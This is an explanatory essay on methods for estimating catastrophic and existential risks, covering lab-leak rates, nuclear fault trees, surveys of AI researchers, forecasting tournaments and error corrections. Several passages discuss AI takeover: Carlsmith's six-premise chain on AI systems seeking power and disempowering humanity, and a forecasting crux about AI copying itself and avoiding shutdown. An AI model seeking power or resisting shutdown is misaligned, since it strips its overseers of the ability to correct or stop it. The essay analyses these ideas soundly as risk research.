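Fouchier pointed to the precautions in his laboratory, where staff work in pairs, handle the virus only in closed cabinets and isolators, wear protective masks, and receive a vaccine against the strain they study. In their 2015 reply, Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed his claim about how much these precautions improve safety, as well as his way of measuring exposure. They preferred data from laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which had three known infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about a 1% chance of infection per full-time worker per year.

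Part of the disagreement is about which laboratory to consider. Fouchier could be right that his own is unusually safe while Lipsitch and Inglesby are right about an average one. A policy for the whole field has to cover average and careless laboratories too.

But no laboratory has operated for a million years, so Fouchier's infection rate cannot be an observed frequency. He had to start from a higher rate and reduce it for each precaution. Multiplying such reductions works only if the precautions fail independently. Suppose four precautions each stop 90% of infections. If they fail independently, one potential infection in 10,000 gets through. But if a worker ignores all four in one case out of 100, at least one in 100 gets through.

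The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance that an accident in this research anywhere in the United States would cause a pandemic. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include other countries. They based their placeholder estimate on the resulting range of 0.016% to 0.8%. The low end of Gryphon's range is below Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate for a single laboratory, but more than 600,000 times Fouchier's.

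### Fault trees

A chain describes one path to a catastrophe, while a fault tree combines several. The failure that the analyst wants to explain goes at the top, with the events that could cause it below. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities if they are independent. An OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough, so the analyst adds their probabilities and corrects for any overlap.

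*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) presents a fault tree for inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, meaning a war in which leaders launch missiles because they wrongly believe they are under attack. The tree excludes deliberate first strikes and accidental launches that no leader ordered.

An OR gate near the top separates false alarms during a crisis from false alarms in calmer times. Each branch then has an AND gate, which requires that a warning system produce a false alarm, that officers consider it serious enough to alert the country's leaders, and that the leaders decide to launch.

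Barrett and colleagues took the frequency of false alarms from US records for 1977 to 1983, when there were 43 to 255 minor alarms and at most two serious ones a year. They assumed that Russian systems worked much the same way. For the annual chance of a crisis, they relied on Hellman's work, with 2% as the most likely value and 6% as the maximum. No leader has launched missiles because of a false alarm, so they estimated the chance of such a launch using the Bayesian method for events that have never happened. They then ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges.

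If launches were possible in calm periods, the median estimate was 0.9% a year, with a 90% interval of 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median fell to 0.3%, with an interval of 0.001% to 5%. Rowe and Beard quote an interval of 0.001% to 7%, which seems to combine the low end of the second interval with the high end of the first.

The model also has the odd property that halving the rate of false alarms reduces the estimated risk by less than half. Officers have dismissed nearly every alarm so far, and each dismissal is evidence that they will dismiss the next one. If there had been fewer alarms, there would be less of this evidence, so the model would give each alarm a higher chance of reaching the leaders.

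The tree may be more useful for comparing policies than for predicting war. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm. In the model, this cuts the median risk from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. An error in the overall frequency of alarms would affect both figures, so the ratio between them may be more reliable than either one. The ratio still depends on the assumption that leaders would use the extra time to discover that the alarm was false.

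A fault tree that treats events as independent can badly underestimate risk if they share a cause. Suppose that leaders launch only if satellites and radar both report an attack, and that each system gives a false report on 1% of days. If the false reports are independent, both systems are wrong on 0.01% of days. If solar storms cause both to give false reports on 0.1% of days, the risk is at least ten times as high. Bayesian networks, which extend fault trees, can represent shared causes, but the analyst has to supply a probability for every combination of causes. Both methods leave out any path to catastrophe that the analyst has not thought of, which is one way a model can be wrong.

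### Carlsmith's six premises

There are no historical counts for an AI takeover, so Joseph Carlsmith used his own credences for every step in the chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the funder Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science or military strategy.

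| Premise, by 2070 | Credence, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
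| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and called it unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations came to mind. When he assigned low and high probabilities to all six premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

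Writing out the premises lets other people replace the numbers they disagree with. A reader who considers the first premise certain and accepts the rest gets 7.9%. Treating the second as certain too, which amounts to full confidence that people will build these systems, gives 9.9%. To reach his revised estimate of more than 10%, Carlsmith must therefore have raised the probability of a later premise or made a larger allowance for catastrophes outside the six-premise path.

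Splitting a claim into many steps can make the product too low, partly because people are often reluctant to give very high probabilities. If ten steps each deserve 98%, the product is 82%, but a cautious person who gives each 90% gets 35%. It is also hard to imagine that the earlier premises are true when estimating a later one. By Carlsmith's fifth premise, AI systems have already caused over $1 trillion of damage and governments have failed to prevent it. Somebody who pictures today's world instead will probably underestimate the chance that things get worse. A catastrophe can also happen by a route the premises leave out, such as developers building dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. Carlsmith accepted that his six premises gave a lower bound for this reason, and suggested adding a percentage point or two.

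Using too few steps can cause the opposite error. Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises, and gave 20% to the last one, that deployed systems disempower humans on a scale that constitutes an existential catastrophe. This premise combines the final three premises of the longer version, whose probabilities multiply to 25%. A reader who saw only the short version might give its last premise 60% without noticing that three separate things have to happen.

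Carlsmith's answer was about 5% with either version. He thought this was a weak check, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Giving each version to a different group of people and comparing their answers would be a better test.

### Near misses and the anthropic shadow

Gordon Woo, whose work Beard and colleagues describe, argues that analysts should include near misses when they estimate the risk of rare events. Suppose that asteroids of a certain size hit the Earth at an average rate of 0.004 a year. The chance of seeing no impact in 100 years is $0.996^{100}$, or about 67%, so an analyst who counted only impacts over that period would probably estimate a rate of zero.

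Suppose astronomers also recorded 40 asteroids of that size passing within ten Earth radii of the Earth's centre. A circle with ten times the Earth's radius has 100 times the area of the Earth's cross-section. If gravity made no difference, about one in 100 of those asteroids would hit. That gives 0.4 expected impacts in a century, or 0.004 a year, even though none occurred.

Engineers can use partial failures in the same way. The Concorde had its first fatal crash in July 2000, when a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank and the leaking fuel caught fire. Hellman points out that before then its tyres had been failing at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and that more than 10% of the failures had punctured a tank. Investigators could have seen the danger before the crash by tracking its first two steps, tyre failures and punctured tanks.

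Geometry shows how many asteroid near misses correspond to one impact, but there is no similar way to work out how many nuclear crises correspond to one war. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, collected 60 historical incidents, including the one nuclear war, and described 14 ways in which a nuclear war could begin. They did not estimate a probability, because experts disagree about how close the incidents came to war.

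During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, the captain of a Soviet submarine may have ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Hellman thinks around 25% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that they would have used it. According to other accounts that Baum and colleagues cite, the submarine never came close to firing. The list of incidents is also incomplete because governments keep some secret. The political scientist Andrew Bennett thinks a fuller list could at least help establish a lower bound on the risk.

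A near miss can be evidence of danger or of safety. A hundred false alarms show that warning systems often fail, but also that people have caught the mistake each time. Analysts need to estimate both the number of alarms and the chance that an alarm leads to war. Counting alarms alone would make a country with cautious officers and a thorough reporting system look especially dangerous.

Another gap in the record is the anthropic shadow. If a catastrophe prevents observers from existing, nobody will find it in their own past. Suppose intelligent life could evolve on 1,000 planets, and huge asteroids strike 500 of them. Intelligent life never appears on 450 of the planets that are hit, but it does appear on the other 50 and on all 500 that escape. Only 50 of the 550 planets with observers, or 9%, have a huge impact in their past, although the true frequency was 50%.

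If $p$ is the probability of the catastrophe and $s$ is the chance that observers still appear after it, the frequency they see is

$$\frac{ps}{1 - p + ps}$$

When $s$ is 1, this equals $p$ and there is no shadow. The records of small asteroids and ordinary epidemics are therefore unbiased in this respect. The problem is greatest for events that would almost certainly have prevented our existence, because we would see a clean record whether they were common or rare. Evidence from elsewhere can help. Lunar craters, for example, do not have the same bias, because an asteroid that hit the Moon would not have prevented anyone from existing.

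### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument is an attempt to estimate humanity's future without evidence about any particular hazard. Brandon Carter, Richard Gott and John Leslie developed versions of it. If you are equally likely to be anyone in the sequence of all humans who will ever live, there is a 95% chance that you are not among the first 5%. In that case, the total number of humans will be less than 20 times the number born so far.

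A common objection to the doomsday argument is that you are more likely to exist if there are more people, which favours a long future and can cancel the argument's pessimism. Simpson (2016) replied in *Apocalypse Now?* by considering many civilisations at once. The universe could contain a huge number of observers because it has many small civilisations or because it has a few large ones, so favouring a larger total does not imply that our own civilisation will be large. In his calculation, there is an even chance that fewer people will be born in future than have been born already. He converted this to a risk of global catastrophe of about 0.2% a year, or 18% over a century. The result still assumes that you are a random draw from all observers, including those on other planets, and some physicists see no evidence for this.

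Beard and colleagues found that different versions of the argument had produced results ranging from less than a 2.5% chance of extinction within 5,100 years to a 20% chance within a century. They rated the argument very low for rigour but thought it might help people choose a prior. Even as a prior, it would apply only to the total risk. It gives a funder no reason to spend money on pandemics rather than asteroids, because it uses no information about either.

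## Eliciting estimates from experts and forecasters

Carlsmith chose every probability in his six-premise chain himself. Researchers who ask other people for estimates have to decide whom to ask, how to word the question and what to reward. In *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, Tonn and Stiefel (2013) compared seven ways to estimate the probability of human extinction, from asking people for a number to building Bayesian networks. Nobody can check such an estimate against the outcome, so they judged each method partly by its accuracy in other fields. They recommended combining the methods.

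### Estimates by one person

Ord gave the best-known set of estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at about one in six, including 10% from AI, 3.3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war. A single author can apply the same definition to every hazard and explain the reasoning behind each number, but this method does not correct for the author's temperament or gaps in knowledge.

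In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Rose Hadshar lists estimates of the risk from AI that range from 0.0005% to Ord's 10%, a 20,000-fold difference. Some of this spread comes from differing definitions, since Ord counts catastrophes that people survive as well as extinction.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Asking many people reduces the influence of any one of them. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, emailing everyone it can find who has published at leading venues for AI research. According to its *FAQ*, the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to reply. AI Impacts also paid respondents and sent many reminders.

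AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It analysed 1,580 replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean was 18.3%, because a minority gave much higher answers. Across all versions of the question, 26% of respondents put the chance at 25% or more.

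The median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but this doubling may reflect only a modest change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% as soon as half of the respondents give 10% or more. In 2024, 51% did. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported that between 38% and 51% did, depending on the wording of the question.

Non-response is harder to assess. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), which presented the 2023 results, argued that researchers who are unconcerned about AI may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts has a good reply to part of this. In 2023, respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, so enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce that figure. But the comparison leaves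 out people who refused because they thought the subject was silly.

AI Impacts also found that women took part at about two-thirds of the usual rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia took part at 84% of the usual rate and gave higher estimates of risk. In 2024, researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented too, because their employers were publishing less than before.

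The 2024 median is sensitive to who replied. If 40% of the people who didn't reply would have given a risk of 10% or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 41%, and the median would fall below 10%, perhaps to 5%. Many AI researchers would still think the risk is substantial.

Wording also affects the answers. AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The general version covers any such outcome from future AI advances, the second covers only outcomes that result from people's inability to control AI, and the third covers only the next 100 years. The general version includes every outcome in the other two, so it should get the highest estimates. But in 2023 the median was 10% for the control version and 5% for the general one, probably because mentioning a mechanism makes a catastrophe easier to imagine.

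The same researchers were even less consistent about the future of their own field. In 2024 they gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked by AI Impacts when machines would be able to take over every occupation, they gave a 50% date of 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the gap had been even larger in 2023, at 69 years. Relying heavily on the difference between 5% and 10% would be unwise when nearly equivalent questions can produce dates half a century apart.

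Portfolio.hu mentions a separate survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. This is consistent with the 10% median, because a researcher can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation.

### Weighting experts by test questions

AI Impacts asks each person once and counts all the answers equally. Other designs change one or both of these. Saeri and colleagues questioned their experts over three rounds, using the Delphi method. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk analysis, developed a way to give more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers are known to the analyst but not to them.

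For each test question, such as the number of deaths in a past epidemic, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the true number is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the high one. These values divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If $p_i$ is the expected share in band $i$ and $s_i$ is the actual share over $N$ questions, the analyst calculates

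$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

This is zero for a perfect match. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst calculates it by comparing $2NI$ with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose there are 20 questions. One expert's ranges miss the truth four times, twice on each side, and the other 16 true answers are split evenly above and below the expert's middle values. This expert's calibration score is 0.62. Another expert, whose ranges miss five times on each side with the other ten answers evenly split, scores about 0.00014. The analyst then multiplies each calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, and usually gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.05, the second expert would have no influence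 on the result.

Ranges also record each expert's uncertainty about their own answer, which a single number leaves out. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report on the LEAP survey, found that this uncertainty accounted for about half of the total variation in its forecasts, and disagreement between experts for the other half.

Cooke's method controls for overconfidence on questions that resemble its test questions, but no test question resembles human extinction. An expert who knows the death tolls of past epidemics may still misjudge whether a pandemic could kill everyone. The method is also poor at testing very small probabilities. If 20 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is an 82% chance that none of them happens. If none does, an expert who said 0.1% for each would look slightly better than one who correctly said 1%.

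### Prediction markets and outcome-based scores

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 30 cents, anyone who thinks the event is more than 30% likely has a reason to buy it, and anyone who thinks it is less likely than that has a reason to sell. Traders lose money when they are wrong, so they have an incentive to find good information and to stay out of markets they know nothing about.

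Prediction markets don't work for extinction, because someone who buys a contract that pays out if humanity goes extinct can never collect. Even someone who thinks extinction is 40% likely should pay nothing for the contract, so its price would be close to zero whatever traders believed.

Scoring rules also give forecasters a reason to understate the risk of extinction. A common rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. People can calculate the score only if extinction has not happened, so a forecast of 0% always gets the best score. Hadshar lists a forecast of 1.9% for human extinction from AI by 2100 from Metaculus, a platform where forecasters compete for points. A forecaster there who cared only about points should have entered the lowest probability the site allowed.

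Bettors can get around the problem by moving the payment forward. Suppose a worried person receives $100 today and must repay $200 in ten years if humanity survives. Ignoring interest, this is a good deal for anyone whose credence in extinction within ten years is above 50%. But if the worried person could have borrowed the $100 elsewhere at 4% a year, they would have owed $148, and the bet is worth taking at any credence above 26%. The terms of such a bet therefore depend on interest rates and whether the lender expects to be repaid, as well as on both people's beliefs about extinction.

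A prediction market could pay out on a catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity, provided the exchange survived, but traders could wait decades for payment. At 4% interest, a dollar due at the end of 2100 is worth about 5 cents now, so they have little reason to tie up their money to correct an error of a few percentage points.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasting tournaments usually score people on events that happen within a year or two. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that this design suits existential risk poorly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good early indicators are hard to find. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which used different rewards.

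It had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar swaps these two numbers, but also reports answers from 88 superforecasters, which would be impossible if there were only 80.) The experts included specialists in AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons and existential risk in general.

The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts and wrote down their reasons alone, which kept the first answers independent.
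2. They joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and revised their forecasts after discussion.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, so that each group had to face the other's arguments.
4. Each team read another team's summary of its reasoning, and members could revise their forecasts again.

Participants could earn bonuses for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The bonuses were meant to stop them from keeping good information to themselves, which is the sensible strategy when a tournament rewards only individual accuracy.

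The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that, by the end of the tournament, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in population below 5,000. The superforecasters' medians by hazard appear below beside Ord's estimates, which have a later deadline and a broader definition.

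| Hazard | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 16.67% |

The organisers asked about pathogens only in a separate survey after the tournament, because their funders worried that discussing engineered pathogens could spread dangerous information. The estimates in the two pathogen rows therefore did not go through the four stages.

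Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Their medians imply that about one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54. They also ranked the other hazards differently from Ord, who considered engineered pathogens 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. The superforecasters thought engineered pathogens were about seven times less likely than nuclear war to cause extinction.

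The superforecasters' median extinction estimates for separate hazards sum to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. Medians need not add up even if each person's answers do, and some people may have allowed for causes that the other questions left out. Some may also have rounded to 1% because it is a convenient small number.

The biggest disagreement was about AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The ratio between their extinction estimates was much larger for earlier dates, at 37 for 2050 (1.1% against 0.03%) and 200 for 2030 (0.02% against 0.0001%).

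Different expectations about the speed of AI progress account for only part of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. In the follow-up survey, participants had to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high.

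Selection may account for some of the rest. According to the full report, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long promoted work on existential risk. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and forecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous users, by which time it was hard to remember the original argument. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear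 war. A general tendency to see the world as fragile or robust would produce that pattern, but specialist knowledge of one hazard would not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

### Reciprocal scoring

For questions with deadlines after 2030, the organisers could not wait for the outcome before paying people, so they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a personal forecast and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. The closer these predictions were to the groups' actual answers, the higher the score.

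Rewarding forecasters for predicting another group's forecast relies on the idea that careful people who look at the same evidence should reach similar conclusions. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard at finding the right answer, their best guess at its forecast is close to their own best estimate of the truth, so they have a reason to work hard as well. They can also receive the reward during their lifetimes, whereas a bet on extinction would pay out only after everyone had died.

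The method's weakness is that it rewards agreement whether or not the agreed estimate is accurate. If forecasters all expect each other to say 1% because it is a familiar small number, they will all score well by predicting 1%. The method works only if the truth is the most obvious answer to converge on, which is doubtful for a question with so little evidence.

In the XPT, participants with high reciprocal scores gave lower risk estimates. Among the top fifth of AI experts by this measure, the median estimate of the chance of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, it was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Hadshar suggests that these lower figures would deserve more weight if skill at reciprocal scoring correlates with accuracy in general. There is some evidence that it does on short-range questions.

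The evidence from the tournament itself is thin. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters and experts were equally good at predicting experts' forecasts, and superforecasters scored higher overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. They may have known many of these people from years of discussing forecasts together. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so a superforecaster with typical views could do well on half of the task without special insight. Someone who had correctly seen a danger that the rest had missed would also need to predict their mistake to score highly.

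### What kept the two sides apart

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts.

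The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued online and held video calls. The concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that the arguments they heard were not the reason for the change.

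Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. Disagreement about whether powerful AI is coming does not seem to explain it either, since the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change somebody's mind, focusing mainly on those that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. By the researchers' measure, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the median pair's gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

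Probability theory makes small effects like this likely. A person's present credence must equal the average of the credences they expect to have later. If $p$ is somebody's present credence in a catastrophe and $p_c$ is what it would become after some event $c$, then

$$P(c) \le \frac{p}{p_c}$$

A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% and would move to 20% after a particular discovery can give that discovery at most a 0.6% chance. Sceptics must therefore already feel almost sure of the answer to any single question that could raise their estimate that far.

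The groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low human well-being, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. The groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with the concerned group giving a median date of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

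These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. Concerned participants were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, while sceptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

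One reader of the study suggested that the concerned group had little choice but to rely on theory, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why the future will be different. Another reader agreed that this was probably true, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the group's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against its argument. The strength of that evidence depends on whether people who forecast well one or two years ahead can also forecast well about 2100. The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it is better evidence about why people disagree than about how common each view is.

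### Percentages, odds and predicted votes

The answer format can affect estimates more than the choice of respondents. In a survey connected with the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely human extinction was. Some gave odds in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in percentages. For scale, one millionth of 5% is 1 in 20 million.

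The experiment varied both the answer format and whether people saw examples. Percentages may lead people to think of whole numbers between 1 and 99, which makes 1% feel like the smallest possible answer, while odds may remind them of lotteries. But the lightning example could have lowered the answers by itself, and readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about which effect was stronger. Researchers could separate the effects by testing percentages and odds in four groups, each format with and without the examples.

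An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect on tournament participants was probably smaller, because most experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would leave estimates differing by a factor of several hundred.

AI Impacts doubts that its respondents write 5% when they mean something tiny. A person who wants to express a very small chance would more naturally write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if those answers were sincere while the 5% answers were mistakes. Researchers who had thought a great deal about the subject, and so had more chances to notice such a mistake, gave similar or slightly higher numbers. These are good reasons to think that the median is not purely a product of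 the format. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by asking a random half of the AI researchers for odds.

Researchers can also misread the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel to predict a vote on which scenario of AI progress would fit the world best, because no objective measure could settle the question. At first, it reported the predicted vote for "rapid" progress as the probability of that scenario.

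People who predict the same vote share can disagree about a scenario's chance of winning a majority. In an invented example, Anna thinks there is a 20% chance that 80% of the panel will choose "rapid" and an 80% chance that 10% will, which averages to 24%. Ben is certain that exactly 24% will. Both answer 24%, but Anna gives "rapid" a 20% chance of winning a majority and Ben gives it none. The institute could have avoided the confusion by also asking for the probability that each scenario would get the most votes. LEAP asked directly for the probability of a catastrophe in Wave 9, so those answers do not have this problem.

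### Forecasts by AI systems

The Forecasting Research Institute's AIRO dashboard uses AI models in place of human forecasters. The models estimate the probability of AI-caused losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of 10% of humanity. Harford reported in September 2026 that their estimates for the largest loss were under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Their estimate for a catastrophe of that size from any cause was 8.5% by 2050.

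AI models can answer thousands of questions and update their forecasts whenever there is news, which no panel of experts would do. They can be more pessimistic than people. Their median of 12.3% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 is more than twice the 5% that LEAP's experts gave, even though AIRO counts only cases in which AI is the proximate cause.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the results of asking 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' extinction question. The headline figure matches the median of the human researchers in the 2024 survey. According to the paper, however, the models' answers probably reflect their training data, which includes published surveys of experts, and choices that developers made in training them. The models are therefore not independent of human forecasters or of each other, and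 their agreement with the researchers is weak evidence that either group is right.

Adding more models does little to help if they share the same errors. If $n$ forecasts are equally reliable and the correlation between the errors of any two is $\rho$, their average is only as good as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.8, four models are worth about 1.18 independent forecasters, and 241 models are worth about 1.25. The same formula applies to people who have read the same books and argued with one another for years.

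AI forecasters may be more useful for studying how the form of a question affects the answer. A researcher can ask a model for a percentage, then ask for odds in a new session where the model has no access to its first answer. People remember their first answers, so a similar experiment on humans needs a separate group for each version of the question.

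## Checking whether a forecast can be trusted

Every check on an estimate of the probability of human extinction is indirect. You can ask how likely it is that the argument behind the number is wrong, or look at the forecaster's record on questions that have already resolved. You can also score forecasters on many unlikely events to find out whether they exaggerate small risks.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

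Suppose a safety report calculates that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the probability of disaster if the report's argument is sound. Let $X$ be the disaster and $A$ the claim that the argument is sound. A disaster must happen either with a sound argument or with an unsound one, so

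$$P(X) = P(X \text{ and } A) + P(X \text{ and not } A)$$

Writing each term as a conditional probability gives

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

The report supplies only $P(X \mid A)$. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. Then

$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

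The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so an independent check of the argument could change the estimate a great deal, while refining the calculation from one in a billion to one in a trillion would hardly change it.

Ord and colleagues think an error rate of one in a thousand may be optimistic. Biomedical journals retract about 0.006% of papers, but according to one statistical model, they would retract 0.1% to 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many seriously flawed papers are also never retracted. But biomedicine may have a different error rate from physics, and many errors don't change a paper's conclusion.

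"Probing the Improbable" divides possible flaws into errors of calculation, model and theory. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out the contribution of lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old using an incomplete theory, because he did not know that radioactivity heats the planet. Rechecking the arithmetic would have caught only the first of these errors.

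The formula changes tiny estimates the most. Fouchier estimated that a laboratory-made influenza pandemic would occur once every 33 billion years, which is an annual risk of about 3 in 100 billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that his argument is flawed, and that if it is, the annual risk is 0.01%, the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. The overall risk is then about one in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times his estimate.

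Doubt about an argument could also lower a probability. An estimate of one in a billion has very little room to fall, so doubt nearly always raises it, but an estimate of 5% could move either way. If you think Carlsmith's argument about AI takeover has a 50% chance of being badly flawed, you also need an estimate of the risk in that case. An estimate of 1% lowers his original 5% to 3%, while an estimate of 20% raises it to 12.5%. The formula doesn't determine which of these estimates is right.

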